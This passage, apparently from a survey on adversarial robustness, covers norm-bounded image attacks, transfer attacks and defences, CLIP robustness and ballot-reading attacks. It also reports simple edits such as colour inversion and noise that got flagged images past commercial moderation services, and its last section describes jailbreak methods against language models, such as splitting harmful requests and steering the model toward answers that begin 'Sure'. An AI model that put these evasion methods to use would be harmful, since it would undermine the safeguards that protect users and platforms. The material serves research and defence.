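In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (October 2026), Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat tested how much L1 attacks rely on large changes to a few values. They kept the L1 budget fixed, at 4 for CIFAR images and 20 for ImageNet, and capped the change to any one value. The attack was kept within both limits at every step, so it could move the unused budget to other values.

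Across 18 combinations of attack and undefended model, attacks kept a median of 97% of their original success rate under caps of 32/255 or lower. In 11 of the combinations, the attack kept at least 95% of its success with a cap of 8/255 or lower, which puts its perturbations inside the usual L-infinity ball for CIFAR. L1 and L-infinity attackers can therefore often use the same images against undefended models.

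Trimming a finished perturbation to fit a cap understates how well the attack works under that cap. With a cap of 16/255, one attack succeeded on 91.94% of images when it searched under the cap, but on 3.83% when the researchers trimmed its perturbations afterwards.

Adversarially trained models behaved less uniformly. At an L1 budget of 4 on CIFAR-10, the L1 version of APGD succeeded on 96.0% of images against an undefended network, 28.5% against an L-infinity-trained transformer, 12.1% against an MSD network and 8.7% against an L1-trained one, though the networks also differ in architecture. Against the L-infinity-trained transformer, APGD lost more than 5% of its successes under every cap tested, even 64/255. This is consistent with the geometry, since the training should have removed many of the spread-out attacks and left the concentrated ones. A second attack, SLIDE, fits the pattern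 less well, as it lost no successes against a similar ImageNet model under a cap of 4/255.

The study also found a hardness inversion, in which the more constrained attack succeeded more often. On an undefended ImageNet transformer, APGD succeeded on 63.50% of images without a cap and on 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped search must have missed some adversarial images. Anyone measuring L1 robustness should therefore also run a capped version of the attack.

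### Architecture and the unseen norms

The design of a network can strongly affect its robustness to norms it did not train against. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, tested L-infinity-trained ImageNet models with AutoAttack in all three norms:

| Model | Clean | L-infinity, 4/255 | L2, 2 | L1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.44% | 35.54% | 18.16% | 3.90% |
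| ViT-S | 66.62% | 36.56% | 41.40% | 21.82% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 72.40% | 48.60% | 38.02% | 14.88% |
| ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem | 72.72% | 49.46% | 48.42% | 24.52% |
| ConvNeXt-B with ConvStem | 75.18% | 56.28% | 49.40% | 23.60% |
| ViT-B with ConvStem | 76.30% | 54.66% | 56.30% | 32.06% |

The first two models come from the same earlier study and had equally long training with one-step attacks. Their L-infinity accuracies differ by one point, but the transformer (ViT-S) is more accurate by 23 points under L2 attacks and 18 points under L1 attacks.

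Standard transformers and ConvNeXts, a modern kind of convolutional network, start by cutting the image into separate square patches. A ConvStem replaces that step with a few convolutional layers that shrink the image gradually. On ConvNeXt-T, it added less than one point of accuracy under L-infinity attacks but about ten points under attacks in each of the other norms. Singh and colleagues do not know why it helps so much.

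Improving accuracy against L-infinity perturbations can even lower accuracy against L2 and L1 perturbations. Adding heavy data augmentation, such as mixing pairs of training images, to ConvNeXt-T without a ConvStem raised its L-infinity accuracy from 41.6% to 46.5%, but lowered its L2 accuracy from 42.4% to 38.1% and its L1 accuracy from 18.9% to 14.9%.

Robust accuracy at one budget therefore predicts robustness in other norms poorly. It is a better predictor for other budgets in the same norm, though models trained at 4/255 still lose accuracy steeply at larger budgets. A ConvNeXt-B with a ConvStem had a robust accuracy of 66.9% at 2/255, 56.1% at 4/255, 43.8% at 6/255 and 30.4% at 8/255. Further training at 8/255 raised its accuracy at that budget to 33.2%.

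The choice of budget can also change which of two designs looks more robust. Two studies disagreed about whether transformers are more robust than convolutional networks, and *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) attributes the disagreement to their different perturbation budgets. It recommends plotting accuracy over a range of budgets instead of reporting it at only one.

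### Unforeseen attacks and ordinary damage

Norm-bounded perturbations are only a small part of what an attacker might do to an image. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark that tests a model on attacks not used in its training, including four new kinds. The paper found that the defences of the time gave little protection against such attacks, and that L-infinity tests alone gave a narrow picture of robustness.

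Images also suffer damage that nobody intended. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts, at five levels of severity. Its usual score, the mean corruption error, compares a model with AlexNet, an early deep network:

mCE = (1/15) Σⱼ (model's error on corruption j) / (AlexNet's error on corruption j).

Each error is an average over the five severities. If a model mislabels 30% of foggy images and AlexNet mislabels 60%, the model gets 0.5 for fog, so lower scores are better.

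Corruptions can be harder to withstand than adversarial perturbations because they can move an image far outside the usual norm balls, but easier because they are not chosen to fool the classifier. Robustness to corruptions does not imply robustness to adversarial perturbations, or vice versa.

Liu and colleagues compared 55 ImageNet models and found that, for a given architecture, adversarial training improved robustness to attacks but lowered accuracy on most of seven collections of altered or unusual images, one of which was ImageNet-C. They argue that adversarially trained models rely more on shape and less on fine texture, and that these features carry over poorly to real changes in the data. Some of the loss may reflect lower clean accuracy. Training first on a larger dataset prepared models better for such changes.

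### Attacks borrowed from another model

An attacker without the target's weights can compute an adversarial image on a substitute model and submit it to the target. Attackers can prepare such transfer attacks without querying the target, so its owner has little chance of noticing beforehand.

In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested them under the same conditions. They used an undefended ResNet-50 as the substitute and an L-infinity budget of 16/255, four times the usual one for robust ImageNet models. The table gives the share of attacked images that each classifier mislabelled.

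| Attack | The ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | Transformer (ViT) | Adversarially trained model | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% | 40.0% | 15.8% |
| FGSM repeated for ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 39.7% | 8.7% |
| The same with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 40.6% | 13.3% |
| Momentum and gradients averaged over nearby images | 99.6% | 70.8% | 31.9% | 41.9% | 22.9% |
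| GRA, a later method | 97.5% | 84.6% | 46.3% | 49.7% | 41.3% |

An attack with ten small steps fools the substitute network almost every time, but the images it produces fool other networks less often than those from a single step. The extra steps probably exploit details specific to the substitute. Momentum and averaging make the perturbation less specific to one network, so it fools other networks more often.

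The adversarially trained model's error rate hardly changes across the first four attacks. The error rate also includes images that a model would mislabel without any attack, and robust ImageNet models often mislabel a quarter to a third of unmodified images. So the attacks probably account for much less of the 40% error rate than it seems.

### MAPE, a defence against transferred images

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MAPE*, propose defending against this with a network that estimates the perturbation in a submitted image and subtracts it before the image reaches the classifier. During training, the attacked images come from ten families of classifier, used one at a time. After each small batch, the program chooses another classifier at random, favouring those whose outputs differ most from the current one's and those it has used least. This is meant to stop the cleaning network from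 specialising in one model's perturbations.

With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the accuracy of the defended classifier, a ResNet-34, depended heavily on what the attacker had:

| Dataset | What the attacker had | Accuracy with MAPE |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary substitute networks | About 95% |
| Mini-ImageNet | Ordinary substitute networks | About 71% |
| Mini-ImageNet | A substitute transformer | 64% to 66% |
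| Mini-ImageNet | A retrained copy of the classifier and defence | 51% to 64% |
| Mini-ImageNet | The actual weights, one-step attack | 22.0% |
| Mini-ImageNet | The actual weights, iterative attacks | 0.1% to 2.3% |

Clean accuracy was 95.4% on CIFAR-10 and 74.9% on Mini-ImageNet (100 classes of small images), so attacks from ordinary substitutes barely reduced accuracy. But the white-box results show that nearly every Mini-ImageNet image has an adversarial version within the same budget, so MAPE protects only because an attacker with a substitute does not find it. An adversarially trained baseline was less accurate against ordinary substitutes, at 56% to 62% on Mini-ImageNet, but kept 15% to 16% accuracy under the iterative white-box attacks.

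MAPE is a reasonable choice for a service that can keep its weights private and whose attackers don't know about the defence. Its advantage shrinks if attackers know about it, because someone with similar training data can build a copy. The tests cover transfer attacks but not attackers who query the service repeatedly.

### Robust models as substitutes

An adversarially trained model may be a better substitute than an ordinary one. Awad and colleagues tested this in December 2025 with four small ImageNet architectures as substitutes and eight larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. They attacked 2,000 images at 16/255. The table gives the targets' average accuracy, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

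| Substitute | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Awad and colleagues suggest that robust models rely on the same features, such as an ostrich's head and legs, while ordinary models rely more on texture and background. A perturbation that disrupts these shared features should therefore fool more models. Their maps of which pixels influenced each model fit this explanation, but the paper shows only a few examples.

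The result is consistent with the argument about the perturbation ball. The robust models were trained on perturbations of up to 2/255, and the attack used perturbations of up to 16/255, eight times that size. The models already kept only 3% to 13% accuracy under a white-box attack at 5/255, so they had little robustness left to lose at 16/255.

Publishing a robust model may help people attack other systems, especially with perturbations larger than the ones those systems were trained against. Keeping such models private would achieve little, because many are already available to download.

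### Commercial image moderation

Deployed systems can fail without any optimised perturbation. *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, July 2026) used about 600,000 queries to test three commercial services that screen images for harmful content. It reports results for seven simple changes: two kinds of blur, two kinds of noise, greyscale, inverted colours and swapped colour channels. None of these changes requires a gradient, a substitute model or any knowledge of the service.

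The table gives the share of pornographic images that a service flagged at first but accepted after the change. For salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, the altered image had to score at least 0.6 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical.

| Change | Amazon Rekognition | Google SafeSearch | OpenAI omni-moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 1.77% | 1.12% | 4.17% |
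| Swapped colour channels | 3.12% | 0.81% | 1.32% |
| Inverted colours | 43.97% | 6.29% | 8.11% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 45.53% | 31.68% | 30.37% |

OpenAI's service was less stable on other material. Inverting the colours of images it had flagged got 34.66% of them past it in a collection of sexual, violent and self-harm images, and 21.47% in a collection of hateful memes. Within the first collection, self-harm images were the easiest to get through.

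These changes are easy to see, and most lie far outside any ball discussed here. For example, inverting a colour value changes it by more than 8 steps unless it starts between 124 and 131. Visible changes are acceptable to someone who streams a pirated boxing match or uploads a banned picture, because viewers only need to recognise what is shown.

The comparison between services is rough, because Alecci and colleagues had to turn Amazon's labels and Google's likelihood ratings into yes-or-no decisions. They also counted only changes from "unsafe" to "safe". Some of those images may have been borderline cases that almost any edit would have changed to "safe", especially in the mixed collection, where OpenAI's service had initially flagged only 704 of 3,010 images.

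Defending against edits such as inversion and greyscale conversion is partly a different problem from defending against gradient attacks. A service can list these edits in advance, so it can train on inverted and greyscale images, or undo an inversion and check the picture again. Alecci and colleagues recommend combining automated moderation with other checks and sending uncertain cases to human reviewers.

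## Robustness on other datasets, tasks and kinds of data

Researchers developed most of these defences on CIFAR-10. Their robustness could carry over to other data if the same training method works on a new dataset, or if an already trained model stays robust on images unlike those it was trained on. It is unclear whether the threat model makes sense for data other than photographs, since a small change to every pixel value has no obvious equivalent in a sentence or a computer program.

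### Repeating the training on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

Adversarial training also works on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, though the best robust accuracies are lower than on CIFAR-10. The last column of the table gives the share of correctly labelled clean images that the network still labels correctly under attack.

| Dataset and L-infinity budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share that survives |
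|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Transformer, Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% | 78% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Transformer, Wu and colleagues | 82.45% | 44.07% | 53% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Best WideResNet on RobustBench | 75.22% | 42.66% | 57% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ConvNeXt-B with ConvStem, Singh and colleagues | 75.18% | 56.28% | 75% |

These figures do not show which dataset is hardest to defend, because the datasets differ in several ways. An untargeted attacker has more wrong labels to choose from when there are more classes, and some of those labels are similar to the right one. CIFAR-100, for example, has separate classes for maple, oak and willow trees. It also has a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10.

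ImageNet's budget is half as large because, as Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, robust ImageNet models cannot withstand budgets as large as those used on CIFAR. Image size may partly explain this. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image has 150,528 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR image, so an attacker can combine many more small changes. Even after further training at 8/255, the ConvNeXt-B in the table keeps only 33% accuracy at that budget. ImageNet therefore looks harder than either CIFAR dataset at equal budgets.

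The methods that helped most on CIFAR-10 also help on CIFAR-100. RobustBench lists the accuracy under attack of one large WideResNet from 2020 as 30.03% without extra photographs and 36.88% with them, a gain of 7 points, compared with 9 points on CIFAR-10. A network of the same design reached 34.64% in 2021 with a million generated images, and 42.67% in 2023 with 50 million better ones. The strongest later attack fooled the 2023 network on only one more test image. MeanSparse disappoints on both datasets. On CIFAR-100 it seems to raise the 2023 network's accuracy to 44.78%, but APGD with BPDA reduces this to 42.25%, slightly below the network's accuracy without MeanSparse.

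Settings and architectures carry over less reliably. Wu and colleagues used a TRADES weight of 3 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on CIFAR-100. They also note that transformers already led the ImageNet leaderboard while WideResNets led both CIFAR leaderboards, and attribute this to ImageNet having more training data. Their results support that explanation, since their transformer overtook the WideResNets only when trained with millions of generated images.

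Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy most on CIFAR-100. Bunzel compared robust and ordinary networks of the same architecture and found that the robust ones had lower clean accuracy, by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Combining a robust classifier with an ordinary one recovers much of the loss. MixedNUTS, which does this, has 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. Its clean accuracy is 8 points higher than that of the best WideResNet, and its robust accuracy is about 1 point lower.

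### New photographs of the same classes

Robust accuracy is normally measured on test images from the same collection as the training images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, instead attacked newly collected photographs, artistic renderings of the same objects, and ordinary pictures with added noise, blur, fog and other damage. The attacker had the usual budget, measured from the new or damaged image. Across 706 models, robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 points on CIFAR-10 and 27 points on ImageNet.

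The best CIFAR-10 model in the study shows where the loss comes from:

| | Usual test images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 93.2% | 76.0% |
| Robust accuracy | 70.7% | 44.4% |
| Share that survives | 76% | 58% |

If the model had still withstood the attack on 76% of the images it classified correctly, its robust accuracy would have fallen to about 58%. So roughly half of the 26-point drop comes from mistakes the model makes without any attack, and the other half from weaker resistance to attack.

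Li and colleagues found that more robust models lose more points of robust accuracy on shifted images, and describe this as diminishing returns. However, the best model keeps a larger share of its robust accuracy (63%) than the least robust model in their main comparison, which keeps 58% (25.3% out of 43.3%). Much of the improvement also carries over to shifted images, where the best model leads by 19 points, compared with 27 on the usual test.

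Some shifts do far more damage than others. CIFAR-10 models lost an average of 32 points under lower contrast and 30 under fog. This may be partly because both bring pixel values closer together, so a change of 8/255 is larger relative to the remaining detail. One training method, HAT, lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with an average of 9. Its rank fell from 22nd on the usual test to 57th when the study averaged results under dataset shifts and unfamiliar attacks.

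For most kinds of shift, robust accuracy on new data rises in a nearly straight line with robust accuracy on the usual test. RobustBench had already reported this pattern, but Li and colleagues point out that it tested only 39 models of two architectures on three shifts. The usual test is therefore reasonable for choosing between models, though it overstates how robust they will be in use. Larger networks, extra data and data augmentation gave little or no improvement beyond what the line predicts. Extending the line suggests that existing methods can reach at most 43% robust accuracy on shifted ImageNet images, though a new kind of method could depart from the line and exceed that.

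### Reusing a robust network for another task

Developers with little data often take a network trained on a large dataset and retrain only its last layer. Shafahi and colleagues tested whether a robust network stays robust after this. They took adversarially trained CIFAR networks, reset some of the final layers and retrained those layers on ordinary images. Robustness stayed the same or rose slightly when they retrained only the end of the network, but dropped suddenly when they retrained more of it.

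The last layer computes each class score from a list of internal features z(x). If w is the list of weights for one class, an attack δ changes that class's score by

w · (z(x + δ) − z(x)), which is at most ‖w‖ × ‖z(x + δ) − z(x)‖.

If attacks barely change a network's features, they also barely change the scores of a new last layer, unless its weights are large. The new layer is therefore somewhat robust even when it is trained without attacked images.

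A network whose last layer is retrained on ordinary images from a new dataset inherits only part of the original network's robustness. The table compares such networks, retrained by Shafahi and colleagues, with networks adversarially trained on the new dataset from the start.

| From and to | Budget | Clean accuracy, last layer retrained | Accuracy under PGD, last layer retrained | Accuracy under PGD, adversarial training |
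|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 72.05% | 17.70% | 45.84% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 5/255 | 88.33% | 22.66% | 53.11% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-100 | 5/255 | 68.88% | 15.21% | 29.54% |

With an ordinary source network, accuracy under the same attack was at most 0.05%. All these results come from 20 steps of PGD, and accuracy would probably be lower under AutoAttack. The comparison changed when there were very few training images per class, as reusing a robust ImageNet network then gave higher clean and robust accuracy than adversarial training on the new data.

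Retraining the whole network on ordinary images can erase its robustness. Shafahi and colleagues reduced this loss with techniques from lifelong learning, which discourage a network from losing what it learned before. This raised the clean accuracy of a robust CIFAR-100 model by about 2 points while preserving its robustness.

*Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) tests whether robust networks are better starting points for new classifiers when only clean accuracy matters. On 12 classification tasks, they matched or beat standard networks, despite being less accurate on ImageNet itself. Shafahi and colleagues found the opposite on CIFAR-10, where the robust source gave 88.33% clean accuracy and the standard one 90.49%. Neither result measures how well the new classifier resists attack.

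### Zero-shot classifiers built on CLIP

CLIP can label images for a task without retraining. It converts the image into a list of numbers u and each written description, such as "a photo of a cat", into a list v. It chooses the description whose v has the highest cosine similarity to u, u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). This calculation has a gradient with respect to the pixels, so PGD works on CLIP much as it does on any other classifier.

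*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (2025) credits TeCoA, a 2022 method, with the first study of robustness in this setting. TeCoA attacks training images and adjusts CLIP's image encoder so that the attacked images match their correct descriptions again. FARE, from the 2024 paper *Robust CLIP*, needs no labels because it trains the encoder to produce nearly the same output for an attacked image as the original CLIP did for the clean one. This also helps the encoder keep what it learned from its much larger original training set.

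Researchers usually test robustness on other datasets by fine-tuning CLIP on attacked ImageNet images and then attacking it on those datasets. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports an average gain in robustness of 6.4% over FARE on 14 of them. It used 20 steps of PGD with a main budget of 1/255, a quarter of the usual ImageNet budget. The confidence-weighting method beat two earlier methods under AutoAttack, a stronger test, on TinyImageNet and 14 other datasets. This method compares the fine-tuned model's predictions on attacked images with the original CLIP's predictions on clean ones, and gives more weight to the images that are hardest to defend.

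Unlike in an ordinary classifier, the wording of the text descriptions is part of the classifier in CLIP. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) found that images attacked using one simple measure of similarity may no longer fool CLIP when richer descriptions replace the original text. Training on these images also made the encoder less robust than training on attacks against the richer descriptions. A claim about CLIP's robustness should therefore state the descriptions used, and a white-box test should use those exact descriptions to compute the attack.

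*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) divides defences for CLIP into those that fine-tune the image encoder on attacked images, those that learn better text prompts, and those that intervene only at test time. Its own method is of the first kind and keeps the fine-tuning close to CLIP's original training. The paper reports that this improves both clean accuracy and the transfer of robustness. Test-time defences need the most suspicion, because an attack that ignores the extra step can make them look more robust than they are, as happened with purifiers.

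### ZePAD and attacks on public encoders

An attacker can also target a public image encoder before knowing which classifier someone will build on it. The attacker looks for a small perturbation that greatly changes the encoder's output, expecting this to mislead any classifier that uses the encoder. An earlier defence, Gen-AF, raised accuracy under such attacks from 35.58% to 62.28%, but lowered clean accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%.

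*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) presents ZePAD, a defence designed to avoid that loss. ZePAD combines two public encoders fine-tuned on attacked images with a third encoder trained only on the user's own clean images. Each encoder has its own classifier, and ZePAD weights their predictions by confidence. Lei and colleagues expect confidence to be higher for the third encoder on clean images and for the other two on attacked ones.

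They report robustness gains of up to 73.86% in certain cases. The results on clean images, averaged over 11 kinds of encoder pre-trained on CIFAR-10, help to explain the other half of the claim:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy with ZePAD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.34% | 93.57% |
| STL10 (photographs of similar objects) | 82.63% | 82.51% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 79.18% | 94.51% |
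| SVHN (house numbers) | 66.41% | 94.59% |

ZePAD hardly changes clean accuracy on images like those used to train the public encoder, but raises it greatly on traffic signs and house numbers. The improvement probably comes from training a new encoder on the user's data, which would raise accuracy even without a defence.

The attacker in this threat model uses the public encoder and does not know the final task. This is realistic for someone attacking many services at once, but much weaker than white-box access to ZePAD. An attacker with access to the whole system could attack the third encoder, which has had no adversarial training, and make its classifier very confident in a wrong label. Selecting an answer by confidence would then probably give the wrong one.

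### Reading marks on ballots

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who controls the printing of ballots and adds faint noise to an empty bubble so that the counting machine reads it as filled in. The bubble must still look empty, because voters handle the ballot. This comes close to something Gilmer and colleagues could not find, a compelling example of a product whose attacker needs a change that nobody notices. White-box access is also plausible, because the latest US voluntary guidelines require vendors to publish how their machines classify marks. The models in the study are ordinary research networks, not copies of any machine in use.

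The standard attacks failed on this task, even though it has only two classes and small greyscale images, 40 by 50 pixels. The table shows the robust accuracy of an undefended ResNet-20 trained on clear and borderline marks. At a budget of 255/255, the attacker can replace a blank bubble with a filled one, so the true robust accuracy is zero.

| Budget | PGD, cross-entropy | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, difference in scores |
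|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 16.6% | 16.8% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 16.6% | 30.4% | 0% |
| 16/255 | 16.6% | 64.7% | 0% |
| 255/255 | 16.6% | 64.4% | 0% |

APGD, normally the stronger attack, did worse than PGD here, and even worse with a larger budget. Ordinary training, with no defence that could have masked the gradients, had made the network so confident that its cross-entropy gradient often vanished. On one image, the two class scores were 49.2 and −48.6, which gives the wrong class a probability of about 10⁻⁴³, and the computer rounded this to zero. On a similar image with scores of 18.5 and −18.1, the probability was about 10⁻¹⁶, which was still large enough to give a gradient.

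The denominator of the DLR loss needs a third-highest score, which a two-class classifier lacks, so Mahmood and colleagues kept only the numerator, which is the margin loss. Attacks using this loss reduced accuracy to zero at the smallest budget.

Some of the apparent robustness on other models was real. Under the corrected attack, a ResNet-20 trained only on clearly blank or filled bubbles kept 92.1% accuracy at a budget of 32/255, four times the usual budget for CIFAR. Filled and blank bubbles differ by far more than 32 intensity levels at many pixels, so a classifier can leave a wide margin between them. But this network was only 78.6% accurate on the dataset that includes borderline marks, which a real counting machine has to read.

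Printing and scanning weakened the attack against most models. At a perturbation size of 16/255, which Mahmood and colleagues judged unnoticeable on paper, all six models misclassified all 500 attacked images of blank bubbles before printing. After printing and scanning, a linear classifier still misclassified them all and one transformer misclassified 86%, but the ResNet-20 misclassified only 4% and two other convolutional networks misclassified none. The researchers had added a network to denoise the scans but did not account for it in their attack, so a better attack might cause more errors.

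Even a small success rate matters in an election. Suppose that 45% of voters choose candidate A, 43% choose B and 12% leave the race blank, and that every ballot carries an attacked bubble for B. The machine misreads 10% of these bubbles:

- B gains a vote on 10% of the blank ballots and rises to 44.2%.
- On 10% of A's ballots, the machine sees two votes and returns the ballot. If 30% of those voters submit it again anyway, those votes are lost and A falls to 43.65%.

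B now wins, even though the classifier has a robust accuracy of 90% on blank bubbles. Mahmood and colleagues reach the same conclusion with similar numbers. No classifier on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has a robust accuracy close to 90%, and even 90% would be too low for a close election.

### Malware, text and audio

An attacker who alters a malicious program must keep it working, and limiting the norm of the change cannot guarantee this. In *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense*, the classifier receives 2,381 measurements of a file, such as its size, number of sections and how often each byte value occurs. Gradient attacks change these measurements within a norm bound chosen so that the program should still work.

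A small change to the measurements may correspond to no real file because, for instance, the number of sections must be a whole number and the byte frequencies must add up to 1. An attacker can also easily make changes that are far outside the budget. For example, adding a large block of unused data to a file may greatly change its size and byte frequencies while the program still works normally. Robust accuracy measured this way can therefore be lower or higher than the accuracy against real attackers.

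The defence reduces the success rate of attacks to between 31% and 37%, while adversarial training reduces it to 28.6%. The paper recommends its own method for its speed, but the comparison is questionable because the method's 1.76-fold overhead is for checking each file, whereas adversarial training's 8-fold to 12-fold overhead is for training, which happens once. The paper also suggests that its method does well against one attack because rounding the measurements disrupts the gradients, which is a reason to suspect gradient masking.

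Adversarial training seems useful for malware. The same paper reports that Lucas and colleagues used it to reduce attack success from 90% to 5% in controlled tests on classifiers that read a program's raw bytes.

An attacker can change a pixel's value from 120 to 121, but text has no equivalent small change because words are discrete. The attacker can use a gradient to choose which word to replace, but the replacement is a jump, and the linear approximation behind gradient attacks may be poor over that distance. The number of changed words also doesn't measure how much the meaning has changed. Adding "not" to a review changes only one word but can reverse the review's meaning, in which case the classifier should change its label.

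Audio is closer to images, because a recording is a list of numbers that an attacker can change slightly by following a gradient. But choosing a suitable norm is difficult. The same small change to every number may be inaudible during loud music and an obvious hiss during silence, so a budget that ignores the surrounding sound will be too large in quiet passages and too small in loud ones.

### Language models

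*Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2026) argues that large language models have made the problems of adversarial machine learning harder to define, solve and evaluate. One of its main examples is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards. Carlini and Tramèr, who broke many of the image defences described here, are co-authors.

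Attacks on image classifiers need a limit on how much the attacker can change the image, because replacing a cat with a dog changes the correct answer. Researchers who study attacks on language models usually allow any prompt, because instructions for making explosives are harmful whatever prompt produced them. Some also let the attacker retrain the model. That would make no sense for an image classifier, since the attacker could train it to be wrong.

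Attack success is also harder to measure for language models than for image classifiers. A wrong label is easy to check, but researchers often use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. That model can make mistakes, and an attack can also cause it to misjudge. Some judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack. A defence can also score well by refusing every request, so evaluators have to measure how useful the model remains.

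Gradient attacks, the main tool for testing image defences, also lose much of their advantage against language models. Researchers have to choose a substitute goal, such as making the model begin its answer with "Sure", and then search through discrete text for an input that achieves it. Rando and colleagues describe this search as close to random and say that people still find better attacks than automated methods do. Most of their evidence on this point dates from 2024 or earlier, however, and AI agents have since become much better at such tasks.

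The paper also sets out four opposing views and answers them:

- Researchers may have given up toy problems because they are finally working on real security. Rando and colleagues accept that this is a valid aim, but want papers to say whether they are studying a real threat or trying to advance scientific understanding.
- Jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than image attacks, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. The reply is that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions.
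- Several layers of imperfect safeguards may be enough. The reply is that complicated and secret systems are difficult for outsiders to test.
- Newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues agree that this may generally be true, but say that it reflects average attacks, and that resistance to the worst ones has barely improved.

The last reply weakens the title's claim, because if nobody can measure worst-case robustness reliably, showing that there has been no progress is as hard as showing that there has been some. The argument that language models lack a good test is stronger. The record of image classifiers supports it, since their progress from 44% to 75% on CIFAR-10 is visible only because everyone used the same budget and much the same attacks.

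Rando and colleagues recommend creating similar problems for language models when the aim is scientific. They say researchers could, for example, study jailbreaks in which the attacker may add only a prefix of fixed length. With 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible prefixes, too many to try. But it would be easy to check whether an attack had followed the rules, as it is with a pixel budget of 8/255.
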